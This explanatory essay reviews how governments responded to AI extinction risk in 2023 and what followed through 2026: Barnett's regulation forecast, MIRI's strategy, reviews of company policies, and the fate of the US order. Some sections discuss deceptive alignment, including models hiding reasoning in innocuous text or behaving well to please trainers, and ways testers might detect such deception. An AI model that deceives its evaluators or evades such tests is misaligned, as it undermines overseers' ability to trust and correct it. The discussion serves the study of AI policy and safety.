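He also noted that the response came soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which suggested to him that the models had alarmed people more than any effort by effective altruists had. If that is right, the alarm should grow even if no one organizes it, because companies will keep releasing better models.

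He therefore expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI improved and more people feared losing control of it. He thought governments would share many but not all of the safety researchers' worries, and would adopt reasonable-looking rules against the most obvious dangers, including an AI seizing power. He expected the rules to fail sometimes, but to be roughly what mainstream safety researchers on LessWrong would write if they were in charge.

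He gave three reasons for this confidence. People plan ahead and often listen to well-informed experts. AI will improve visibly over several years, so researchers can study the faults of weaker models and demonstrate them to officials before the most dangerous models exist. And people naturally care about safety, especially about AI not killing everyone.

Two of these reasons had some support by November 2023. Officials had listened to experts, at least enough to quote the extinction statement in speeches, and Sunak had felt a need to reassure the public about it. The claim about visible progress over years was a prediction. It fit the progress from earlier language models to GPT-4 well, but that was not enough to tell whether later progress would be as gradual.

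The expectation that rules would keep tightening was also an extrapolation. It rested on one case, in which government attention jumped after AI capabilities did. Nobody had yet seen how officials would react to the next few jumps in capabilities, when the technology would be more alarming but also more profitable and more familiar.

### The forecast about deceptive models

Barnett applied his argument to a policy that pessimists considered especially unlikely. He had asked Habryka what governments still would not adopt, and Habryka had answered, "Any kind of eval system that's robust to deceptive alignment."

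Barnett gave a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He listed several methods that such rules might require:

- Testers could put the model in a thorough simulation and watch what it does.
- They could alter its weights slightly, as if making it drunk, and then question it in many different situations.
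- A second model could act as a lie detector and judge the first one's answers.
- Researchers could use interpretability to look for hidden motives inside the model.
- They could make many slightly different copies, in the hope that at least one is honest and exposes the others.

He raised the range to between 75% and 94% if transformative AI arrives before 2035. Transformative AI here means roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The higher figures fit his view that rules follow capabilities. The midpoints of his two ranges are 75% and about 85%. If transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, those midpoints would imply about a 65% chance of such rules if it does not arrive by then.

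This forecast was much more precise than most others in the argument, and Barnett wrote a question about it for the prediction market site Manifold. *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, a later page of prediction markets, lists a question on deception rules before 2035 at 82%. But the forecast is weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe than it may seem. Barnett did not claim that any of the methods was foolproof, and one of his critics bet "yes" on his question while expecting that people would still be mostly unable to detect and fix deceptive alignment in 2035.

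The deadline is also a problem, because a law passed in 2034 would make the forecast correct even if transformative AI had arrived in 2030 and developers had already released the models that most needed testing. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rules have a 75% chance of passing, a 50% chance of coming before the first dangerously deceptive model if they pass, and a 40% chance of catching that model if they come in time. They would then have a 15% chance of preventing the harm.

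### Can governments get the details right?

Barnett saw two ways society could fail to address deception by AI models. Officials might not worry about it, or they might worry and then feel reassured when a model passed a superficial test. He doubted that either would happen, for the same reasons he had expected regulation. He also asked whether Habryka's standard required catching every deception, however small, or only catching the most dangerous kinds most of the time, since the first would be far harder.

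Martin had argued in 2020 that forecasters underrate how strongly societies react to crises. He thought the new British AI Safety Institute had already answered the first worry. It planned to test AI systems for abilities and tendencies that could lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving human operators, replicating independently and adapting to human intervention. Martin noted that a major government was funding this work even though, in his view, nobody had yet observed a real case of deceptive alignment. Four days earlier, Yudkowsky had published a story in which "AI safety" had come to mean protecting the reputations of AI companies.

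This was some of the best evidence for Barnett's view. Deceptive alignment had been discussed mainly by alignment researchers, and a government indifferent to catastrophe would probably not have included anything like it in an institute's first plans.

Martin called the second worry close to disproved as well, because the institute intended to work with outside specialists such as Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception and takes the difficulty of alignment very seriously. That conclusion was premature, because an institute can plan a serious test and still produce a weak one, and a test can give false reassurance only after a model has passed it. Barnett's forecast was also about what the United States would require by law, whereas the institute's founding was evidence about what Britain would study.

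A LessWrong commenter who liked the executive order and had become more hopeful because of it still doubted that governments could be precise enough. The commenter argued that people use "deception" for several different things, each of which may need its own test. An AI may lie to other players in the board game Diplomacy, a chatbot may deny something it ought to know is true, and a model may hide reasoning inside harmless-looking text. A model may also behave well because it has worked out what its trainers reward, which is the case closest to deceptive alignment. If a rule only required developers to test for deception, they could comply by checking only for false statements.

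The commenter thought that even the easier cases would require burdensome tests with the tools of 2023, and that the most serious cases would have to wait for much better interpretability. Officials can be right about the direction of policy long before anyone knows how to write such a test. A government cannot require a reliable method that scientists have not invented, although it can fund the research or stop companies from releasing models until the method exists.

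Barnett expected regulators to adapt. He argued that if deception proves very hard to catch, evidence of this will accumulate, partly because researchers can deliberately train small models to deceive and see which tests fail to detect it. Officials can then tighten the rules. He gave this as a reason to start with modest regulation and adjust it, rather than immediately impose an indefinite worldwide pause.

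The experiments he mentioned matter because without them officials would have to learn from real failures, and they would not notice the failure if a model deceived them successfully. But a small model trained to deceive may be easier to catch than a large one that learns to deceive without anyone intending it, so regulators who rely on the small models could still tighten the wrong test.

Officials might also have trouble planning ahead. According to one account quoted in the LessWrong discussion, people at the Bletchley summit talked about generative AI and larger models but hardly mentioned agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The person who gave it suggested that agents still worked too poorly for officials to imagine what better ones would do. If so, governments respond to abilities they have seen, and their rules would come late for each new kind of danger.

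### From attention to law

Harrison Durland, who commented on Barnett's essay, asked for case studies or a base rate to indicate how often political attention of this kind leads to real action. Without such evidence, he feared that governments would delay their measures, weaken them or redirect them to smaller risks, and then move on to the next crisis. He agreed that the events of the previous few weeks should change the minds of people such as Soares who had expected governments to do nothing useful.

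Nobody in the discussion supplied the base rate. Barnett relied on his general impression of the history. He said in a later comment that societies tend to overregulate technologies and that he could hardly name one they currently underregulated. Someone suggested synthetic biology and gain-of-function research as counterexamples, and thought AI needed stricter rules to keep foreign states from stealing it.

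Even if Barnett is right about overregulation, that does not answer Durland, because a country can regulate a technology heavily without addressing its worst danger. Strict rules on privacy, copyright and discrimination could make AI companies' work slow and expensive without requiring anyone to look for deceptive alignment. A suitable base rate would count the cases in which officials warned of a particular danger early and then passed a rule that reduced it.

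Another commenter gave about a 40% chance that by late 2025 respected safety researchers from different camps would clearly regard Biden's order as largely unhelpful. The commenter imagined that the order might serve as cover for speeding up AI, or might move safety researchers into impressive-looking government jobs with little influence. Barnett replied to such critics that he was forecasting a direction, and that he did not expect the 2023 measures to be enough because governments had written them when AI still had a tiny effect on the world.

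His argument therefore depends on attention lasting. Earlier in 2023, one researcher had worried that the warnings about extinction had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the public might see useful products and some ordinary harms by 2028 and decide that the experts had raised a false alarm. Politicians who had warned of extinction would be embarrassed and harder to persuade again just as the danger became serious.

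Critics of this idea replied that even if progress was slower than expected, AI would still be improving impressively in the early 2030s and would keep people uneasy. Someone else thought this was too hopeful, because people who enjoy a technology and have seen no disaster may become less willing to believe one could happen, and ordinary harms such as lost jobs and misinformation may lead to rules that do little for safety. Both sides assumed AI would improve but disagreed about whether that would frighten or reassure people, and the events of 2023 could not settle the question.

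Later events made Durland's worry look reasonable. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the second Trump administration consistently moved American policy towards deregulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Federal policy moved in the opposite direction, so neither better models nor public concern guarantees stricter rules in any given year. Policy could reverse again before Barnett's 2035 deadline.

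### Industry influence and sudden progress

A LessWrong commenter expected AI companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, a problem known as regulatory capture. The commenter argued that oil, gas and drug companies do much as they like despite regulation, because politicians respond to money. Tobacco and asbestos companies sold dangerous products for decades before regulation seriously hindered them, and those dangers were much easier to understand than the risks of AI. The commenter added that technology changes faster than legislation, so by the time Congress agreed on a technical question about AI, the question might no longer matter.

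Governments eventually acted against tobacco and asbestos, which gives Barnett some support. But they acted slowly, and a similar delay would be a problem for anyone with short AI timelines. A rule that comes thirty years after the first clear evidence may still save many lives from a disease that kills people steadily, but it can't prevent a catastrophe in the tenth year. Barnett might answer that people will fear AI much more than they feared cigarettes, although frightened people can also accept a weak rule that a company recommends.

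AI companies have since directly helped draft rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed on June 2, 2026, one day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. The proposal does not prove regulatory capture, since legislators need information that only developers have, and a company can sincerely want some regulation, as Altman appeared to in 2023. But *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that lobbying led the American government to shelve even a voluntary disclosure regime, which is closer to what the commenter feared.

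Even honest regulators could fail if AI improved suddenly. Another commenter accepted that governments could keep up with AI while it improved gradually, but thought they might fall behind once AI systems could do all the work of improving themselves. In 2023, people still did most of the important parts of that work.

Barnett's second reason assumes that AI will not outrun governments in this way, or at least that dangerous abilities will appear slowly enough for people to study them. The 2023 response is not evidence for or against this assumption, because how governments act doesn't indicate how fast a self-improving AI would advance. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is likely should, like Manheim, limit their optimism to scenarios without one, unless governments adopt rules in advance that stop companies from starting a fast takeoff.

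### Should people stop campaigning for regulation?

Because Barnett expected substantial regulation in any case, he wanted effective altruists to work on making it thoughtful, well-targeted and based on good evidence. He was skeptical of broad public campaigns, and especially of a proposal from the previous year to slow AI down with "stupid regulations".

Barnett's example of a bad rule was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties to stop online copyright violations. The act made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works, even when the copying itself was legal. Some critics argued that this made computers less secure by discouraging research on encryption, and did little to reduce illegal copying. Barnett concluded that legislators who do not fully understand a technology can easily get its regulation wrong.

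The example supports his advice better than his forecast. Congress took copyright violation seriously and acted while the internet was new, but in his view it still wrote a harmful rule. He expected legislators to do better with deceptive alignment, which is much harder to understand than copying, because he thought they would listen to experts and correct their mistakes as evidence came in. By his own account, the copyright act shows that they don't always do this.

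One person who discussed the essay with Barnett pointed out that the value of his advice depends on timelines and alignment difficulty. If dangerous AI is close and alignment is very hard, a badly written rule does little harm, because the disaster would probably have happened anyway. If dangerous AI is further away and alignment is fairly easy, a rule that backfires may be a bigger danger than misalignment. Barnett did not see strong evidence that alignment was too hard for normal regulation to help, and he acknowledged that he and supporters of a pause often disagreed more about how hard alignment is than about how society would respond.

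Other critics said that most people in AI governance were already trying to improve the content of the rules. Barnett agreed and said he supported that work. He wanted the field to reconsider which problems would remain neglected, and suggested long-term value drift, in which AI systems' values gradually change until they no longer match what people want. Another participant pointed to funding for AI safety research, which nobody seemed likely to increase substantially without a deliberate effort.

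The most direct objection was that the 2023 response had not come by default. A LessWrong commenter argued that people in and around the AI safety community had put a huge amount of work into these policies, and that the world would look very different without them. On this view, 2023 showed that organized efforts to govern AI can succeed, so people should do more of what was working. Someone who agreed added that lobbyists against regulation were becoming more active, so safety advocates would need more people.

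Ulrik Horn offered some evidence for the influence of funded groups. In a ranking of think tanks working on AI, the Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's research center at Oxford) and the Future of Life Institute both placed above Chatham House, a much older and better-known British institute. Siebe Rozendal warned against relying on this ranking because several rather unknown institutes also did well in it, but he agreed with the general point. He argued that years of earlier work had made the risk credible, so that scientists such as Hinton and Bengio could easily read the arguments and speak openly about their concerns.

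That weakens Barnett's inference from timing. GPT-4 may be why governments acted in 2023 and not in 2021, but officials who suddenly wanted advice found reports, specialists and policy proposals that others had spent years preparing. That earlier work is why some governments talked about losing control of AI and not only about jobs and privacy.

Other countries provide a rough test of whether governments regulate AI without much help from people worried about catastrophe, and evidently they do. One commenter suggested looking at China, where concern about extinction from AI was less popular and less influential. China introduced rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, and in 2023 it added rules for generative AI and a standard for checking training data and testing model outputs. The European Commission had also proposed the AI Act before extinction from AI became a mainstream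 topic.

But the Chinese tests did not focus on catastrophic risks. The same commenter thought that worries about those risks had clearly influenced important parts of Biden's order, and that without them it would have looked more like the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Another person noted that a 2019 Chinese white paper had mentioned self-improving algorithms, so concern about control was not confined to the West. However, mentioning a risk in a white paper does not require anyone to test for it. The comparison with China mostly suggests that some regulation would have come anyway, but that the parts aimed at loss of control owed much to advocates.

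Barnett said he drew the same lesson, that governments are very willing to regulate and the hard part is making regulation effective. But his forecast about deception concerns the kind of rule that seems to have needed advocates in 2023. If advocates move to other problems because they expect such rules to appear by default, they may remove one of the main reasons to expect them.

A critic also complained that Barnett's question on Manifold would only show what happened while safety advocates kept working, not what would have happened without them. Barnett saw little value in predicting what would happen without advocates, since they would almost certainly intervene. That is a fair answer for someone estimating the risk, because the estimate should include whatever advocates are likely to do. But an advocate deciding whether to stop needs to compare what would happen with and without that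 work, which Barnett's answer doesn't address.

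## Why did some researchers think the 2023 measures changed little?

People who thought the 2023 measures changed little mostly agreed with Barnett about what governments had done, but they judged it by different standards. Some asked whether the measures would prevent extinction if alignment is extremely hard, and others asked whether they were as strict as the rules for new drugs. A measure can fail both tests and still be better than nothing, so people could read the same executive order and judge it very differently.

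### MIRI's change of strategy

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands.

MIRI's leaders had expected very little of governments, and they admitted being surprised in 2023 by how readily policymakers and the public listened to arguments about extinction, and by their fairly sensible response. In March, TIME published an article by Yudkowsky that called for shutting down advanced AI development worldwide, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI's new chief executive attended one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests for their p(doom) while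 senators and their staff took notes.

Yet MIRI found the outlook only "a little less bleak" than a year earlier, and thought its policy work "very unlikely to save us". It chose this work because every other plan it knew of looked even less likely to succeed. It had become more hopeful about public communication but less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made it more plausible that someone could build a catastrophic AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. MIRI's new strategy is therefore not evidence that its p(doom) had fallen by much.

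A surprise about governments can matter little to someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard. In an invented example, two people both raise their probability of a strong government response from 2% to 60%.

| | Alignment moderately hard | Alignment extremely hard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of dangerously misaligned AI | 35% | 95% |
| Society fails if governments are inattentive | 90% | 99.5% |
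| Society fails if governments respond strongly | 60% | 97% |
| Risk estimate before the surprise | 31.3% | 94.5% |
| Risk estimate after the surprise | 25.2% | 93.1% |

The person in the last column is just as surprised as the other, but their estimate of the risk falls by only 1.4 points because they think even a strong response nearly always fails. The chance they assign to avoiding catastrophe rises from 5.5% to 6.9%. This increase of about a quarter could justify a new strategy, but it leaves them almost as worried as before.

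Their pessimism depends on the belief that nobody will solve alignment in time. A defender of MIRI's strategy acknowledged that without this belief they would be much less keen on government intervention. One commenter on the strategy update doubted it, estimating that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem. The commenter thought so few attempts were weak evidence of doom, and that progress might come suddenly, as it did in physics with Einstein.

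People inside MIRI also disagreed. Lisa Thiergart wanted it to keep a substantial focus on research, especially research that regulators could use to write safety standards. She expected that persuading decision-makers at AI companies would do more good over the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation.

### Yudkowsky's minimum

Yudkowsky had stated his own standard seven months before Biden signed the executive order. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, his March 2023 article for TIME, he argued that a six-month pause was far too short. AI had taken more than sixty years to get from an idea to its current abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe, even just in the sense that it does not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. He added that researchers would have to succeed on the first try, because nobody would be alive to learn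 from a failure.

He therefore thought the minimum was an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, under an international agreement with real enforcement. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. If alignment needs thirty years and AGI is nine years away, governments would have to delay AGI by about twenty years. Neither the executive order nor the Bletchley Declaration required anyone to delay a training run.

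In the likely case that governments refused a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to. Progress toward an off switch is much easier to make than progress toward a moratorium. Biden's reporting rules would count, because officials can't shut down a project they don't know about, and they would learn about some of the largest ones through the rules.

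### Soares's review of the British requests

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Soares reviewed the requests and the answers in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, published on the eve of the summit. He thought most of the requests were fine.

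| What the government asked about | Soares's opinion |
|---|---|
| Responsible scaling of capabilities | No scaling is responsible at present, but companies should start to state when they would pause |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | Harmless at least, and useful if they show sooner that a shutdown is necessary |
| Reporting and sharing information | Clearly good |
| Security, including for model weights | Good, but the government should say that companies can't keep publishing weights indefinitely |
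| Ways for outsiders to report flaws | Does no harm |
| Labels for AI-generated material | Good, especially if officials learn to track down violators |
| Research on the risks of AI | Important, but framed in a doubtful way |
| Preventing misuse | Reasonable, but little defense against extinction |
| Checks on training data | Fine, but minor |

Soares's view of alignment affected his other criticisms, including that of the request about research. The government had asked companies to "identify and address" emerging risks, as if a company could watch its models for bad behavior, fix each problem and carry on. Soares thought it quite likely that the current approach to AI could not be made safe for superintelligence and that companies would have to abandon it. If so, a company could satisfy the request by fixing problems one at a time and still end in disaster.

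He found two serious omissions. The first was independent risk assessment. He proposed that a panel of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, estimate how much danger each company was creating. In principle, a company would then pay a premium to the people it endangered. He wanted independent estimates because every company would claim to be careful enough, and a written policy does not show how the company behaves.

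The other omission was a plan for what to do if tests revealed a danger and the leading companies admitted that they couldn't proceed safely, with smaller groups not far behind them. Soares asked what would happen in that case. Testing alone is not such a plan, and the better tests are at finding problems that nobody can fix, the sooner governments will need one.

Besides these two measures, he wanted governments to limit computing power and capabilities, centralize and monitor AI chips, and stop the development of better chips indefinitely. He left out alignment research because he doubted that officials could tell whether it was making progress. He preferred funding alternatives such as enhancing human intelligence or copying a human brain in software.

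Soares ranked Anthropic's policy first, closely followed by OpenAI's. DeepMind's and then Microsoft's came well below them, Amazon's was far worse, and Meta's was last by another wide margin. He did not review Inflection, which had joined the list late. He had first placed Microsoft above DeepMind, but changed his mind after his colleague Matthew Gray pointed out that DeepMind had discussed bioweapons while Microsoft had mentioned no catastrophic risk. Gray considered OpenAI and Anthropic about equal.

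Reviewers at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) read the same documents and also ranked Anthropic first and Meta last. But they asked only whether each company had done what the government requested, while Soares asked whether the policies were good. He gave every company an F, though he said some earned a much higher F than others. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called Soares "the world's toughest crowd" and also ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

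### The comparison with drug approval

One could find the measures weak without expecting extinction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, had proposed to the Senate that the US government approve AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. In *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*, he called the order a great start but "a long long way" from that process.

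A drug company can't sell a drug until it gives the FDA evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks and the agency agrees. As Marcus read the order, an AI company could find a clear danger, tell the government and release the model anyway. He wanted independent scientists to review the evidence first. He also passed on a warning from the engineer Missy Cummings that the most important rules covered only foundation models, so companies might add other components and claim that their product was something else.

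Marcus was working from a White House fact sheet because the full text had not yet appeared, which may have affected his assessment. According to Mowshowitz's *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Barnett also thought at first that the order barely dealt with the important issues, but changed his mind after reading all of it. Marcus's main complaint still applied to the final order, which contained no approval process.

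Experts disagreed about what would happen if a model failed its tests. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who called this "totally unclear". The economist Samuel Hammond expected the government to step in, and thought the Defense Production Act let officials block a model's release or even order its deletion. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, considered even the reporting requirement a "very aggressive" use of that law, and said action against an unsafe developer might not survive a legal challenge. Toner concluded that Congress would have to grant the missing powers.

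FDA-style approval would have filled the gap Marcus saw, but not the one that worried MIRI. Drug regulators can run trials on a limited number of patients and stop if something goes wrong. But tests of an AI model might miss deceptive alignment, and a very capable model could be dangerous during training, before anyone applied for approval. The campaign group PauseAI welcomed the Bletchley testing agreement but made a similar point, arguing that governments would eventually need rules that apply before training.

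Marcus also thought the British summit focused too much on long-term risks. He and MIRI both wanted stronger rules, but a licensing system that dealt well with bias, fraud and unsafe medical chatbots could have satisfied him.

### Better than no order

Mowshowitz came to a more favorable conclusion because he compared the order with having no order. After reading nearly 20,000 words of it for *On the Executive Order*, he wrote that it "mostly demands a lot of reports", almost all from government employees. He found few immediate actions apart from easier immigration for skilled AI workers and steps towards safeguards on synthetic DNA.

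He still called the reporting threshold for large models "the biggest game in the whole document". In his view, a sufficiently capable model is dangerous even if nobody plans to misuse it, so rules about particular uses would come too late. Officials can observe computing power before a model exists. He concluded that anyone worried about extinction should be glad of the order, even though it contained no substantive rules yet.

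He thought the definition of AI might cover an automatic toilet flusher and miss a system that sets its own objectives. He was also concerned that people might mistake the order for real action, which would crowd out stronger measures.

His assessment of the Bletchley summit was similar. He was disappointed that the declaration left out existential risk, and that Sunak, who had spoken about it plainly before, did not do so in his closing speech. He also doubted that national security officials worried about anything beyond foreign adversaries misusing AI. But he called the summit a success because governments had agreed to hold two more. He said that if someone had told him six months earlier how far governments would get, he would have been thrilled.

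Soares and Mowshowitz could therefore agree that nobody had done enough and still feel differently about 2023, because Mowshowitz judged governments by the progress they had made and Soares by how much they still had to do.

### Why was a moratorium not on the table?

On a forum for effective altruists, one critic of Barnett's essay found it worrying that the summit had not even considered a moratorium. Barnett had said he saw no strong evidence that alignment was too hard for ordinary regulation. The critic replied that there was no strong evidence for the opposite either, and that doom was the default outcome of building AGI. The critic added that people seemed to accept about a 10% risk of catastrophe from AGI, at least a thousand times the risk they would accept from nuclear power.

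The nuclear comparison puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a company that wants to build a reactor must show that it is safe. If the same rule applied to AGI, uncertainty about alignment would be a reason to stop. Barnett was forecasting regulation and wanted evidence before he supported a costly worldwide pause, so he saw the same uncertainty as a reason to begin with modest rules and adjust them.

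Some scientists thought a moratorium was impossible in practice. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Marc de Kamps of the University of Leeds argued that countries would never agree on how it should work, and that nobody could draw a line between useful and risky technology. A compute threshold partly answers the second objection, because it can limit large training runs without anyone having to judge each piece of research. But the threshold would be crude, and better algorithms would keep making models below it more capable. His first objection is harder to answer, because the countries at Bletchley had not agreed to any limit on training.

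Other academics in the Science Media Centre's collection wanted something firmer than the declaration but did not ask for a moratorium. Robert Trager of Oxford said that governments seemed to be continuing with voluntary regulation, which was "very likely to be insufficient". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge was more encouraged because he thought the list of signatories, including Kenya, the United States and China, showed much more room for agreement than people often assume. But he said the test would be whether concrete steps followed.

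Other proposals went further than a declaration but stopped short of a moratorium. Around the time of the summit, a group of Chinese and Western scientists that included Bengio and Stuart Russell recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level. They wanted governments to define red lines and to shut down any AI system that crossed one, including all its copies. Under their proposal, which closely resembles MIRI's off switch, developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines.

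### The case for groundwork

Supporters of partial measures argued that stronger rules need information and expertise that governments lacked at the start of 2023. To enforce a limit on training, officials have to know who owns large computing clusters, what those companies are training and how to test the result, and they need staff who understand the answers. The reporting rules and the new institutes began to provide some of this.

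Britain made clear progress in hiring. When Ian Hogarth took charge of the Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023, his department had one full-time researcher on frontier AI. By late October, the taskforce's researchers had a combined 150 years of experience in the field, although Hogarth could not match the salaries that AI companies paid. With only one such researcher, the government could hardly have tested the leading models, though the new team's experience did not prove that its tests would work.

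The order also created legal categories that later rules could use. One online commenter compared AI models with restaurants, for which a new fire-safety rule is fairly easy to pass because the law already defines restaurants and officials already track them. Before the order, the American government had no comparable way to refer to a model's weights or the computation used to train it. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* makes the same argument about the reporting duty, saying that officials could extend it to more models fairly easily once the basic framework was in place and the courts had upheld it.

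More models would have come under the rules even without an extension. Henshall cites estimates from the research organization Epoch that GPT-4 was trained with about a fifth of the computation set as the general threshold, and that training computation had been doubling every six months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about fourteen months.

MIRI accepted part of this argument despite its pessimism. It thought that even if officials were not ready to halt large training runs, their early policies could set precedents to build on if they became more alarmed later, such as after a major AI disaster that humanity survived. Soares called reporting clearly good and advised governments to build the systems for it.

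Mowshowitz's worry about crowding out is a serious objection to weak measures, even for someone who agrees that they build useful skills, because the value of this groundwork depends on whether anyone later builds on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments have a 20% chance of one day trying to halt dangerous training, and that the attempt would succeed 30% of the time without groundwork and 50% of the time with it. Groundwork then raises the chance of a successful halt from 6% to 10%. But if the early measures make officials complacent, so that the chance of an attempt falls to 12%, the chance of a successful halt drops back to 6%.

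The measures could also come too late. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey feared that AI would already have moved on by the time the new institutes were set up and knew how to operate. Someone who expects AGI in thirty years can see a slow start as useful preparation, but if AGI is nine years away, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers, governments might spend much of the available time building the capacity to act.

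### Critics who thought the order went too far

Other critics thought the measures did too much. Ronald Bailey, a writer for the libertarian magazine Reason, could not see how slowing American AI would help national defense when foreign competitors did not have to follow the rules and could catch up (Reason, 2023). The AI researcher Andrew Ng objected to the compute threshold because computers keep improving, so small companies would eventually reach it too. He wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, such as medical or financial products, instead of the models themselves.

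Many of these critics worried less about the reports than about what might follow them. The investor Paul Graham warned that the government was heading towards "regulating private individuals' computing at an exponential rate". Mowshowitz agreed that regulation in other fields often grows until it does real harm. But he wanted this threshold to lead to limits on the most powerful models, because he knew of no other proposal that could plausibly delay AGI until people could build it safely.

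## Did the response last, and which forecasts of 2023 have held up?

The US government dropped much of its 2023 response in 2025, while Britain kept its testing institute and the European Union moved on to enforcing its AI Act. In 2026, the US government became worried about AI again and in some respects went further than it had under Biden, but by early December Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models. Few of the 2023 forecasts allowed for a response that would weaken and then come back.

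### Would the 2023 measures endure?

Durland had feared that governments would weaken their measures and then move on to the next crisis. He was soon right about the executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. By then, the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule on reporting large models but had not finalized it.

The retreat had begun before Trump took office. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Newsom objected that it covered only large, expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. OpenAI also opposed the bill and wanted safety rules to come from the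 federal government, little more than a year after Altman had asked the Senate for licensing.

One commenter on Barnett's essay worried that a government would pass mostly sensible rules but leave a huge gap for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Another thought the United States might ban or seriously restrict these models, because Biden had asked in his order how companies secured their model weights. The consultation he ordered ended in July 2024 with advice to monitor open models but not restrict them for now. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release more of them.

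The American safety institute survived, but it is weak. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and in 2026 added "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, to the name. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the center has about $10 million a year, roughly one eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear this will let politics influence the results, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

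Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute began to focus on crime and national security and stopped working on bias. This mattered less for catastrophic risk than it might seem, because the institute continued to test the most capable models and study how people could lose control of them, so Martin had been right to take its first plans seriously.

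The British tests still depend on companies being willing to share their models, and also on the US government. According to an October 11, 2026 Telegraph report cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, the Trump administration asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, then reversed course. The testing agreement that Sunak announced in 2023 had no legal force to prevent such a request.

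The summits also continued. Mowshowitz had called Bletchley a success because governments agreed to hold two more, but that agreement did not keep the later summits focused on safety. At the first, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model. The French government called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. India held the next meeting in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit, with an emphasis on economic development and access to the technology.

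The scientific report that Bengio agreed to lead at Bletchley fared better, with full editions in 2025 and 2026. In general, the parts of the 2023 response that produced information have lasted longer than those that required companies to act.

### Did governments regulate anyway?

Barnett had expected regulation to become stricter as AI improved. In 2025 the American federal government moved toward looser regulation even though models kept improving, so better AI does not always bring stricter regulation. His expectation fits events in Europe and the American states better, and it fits federal policy better from the middle of 2026.

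The European Union now has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, one tenth of Biden's general threshold. Developers of such models must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. A code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance lists loss of control as a systemic risk.

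The European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT was released, but negotiators added the rules on systemic risk in late 2023, after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Those rules, the most relevant part of the Act here, are therefore not a clear example of regulation by default.

California passed a weaker law on its second attempt. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first bill. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The people who had defended the order as groundwork were right in this respect, since state legislators reused its threshold even after the order was revoked.

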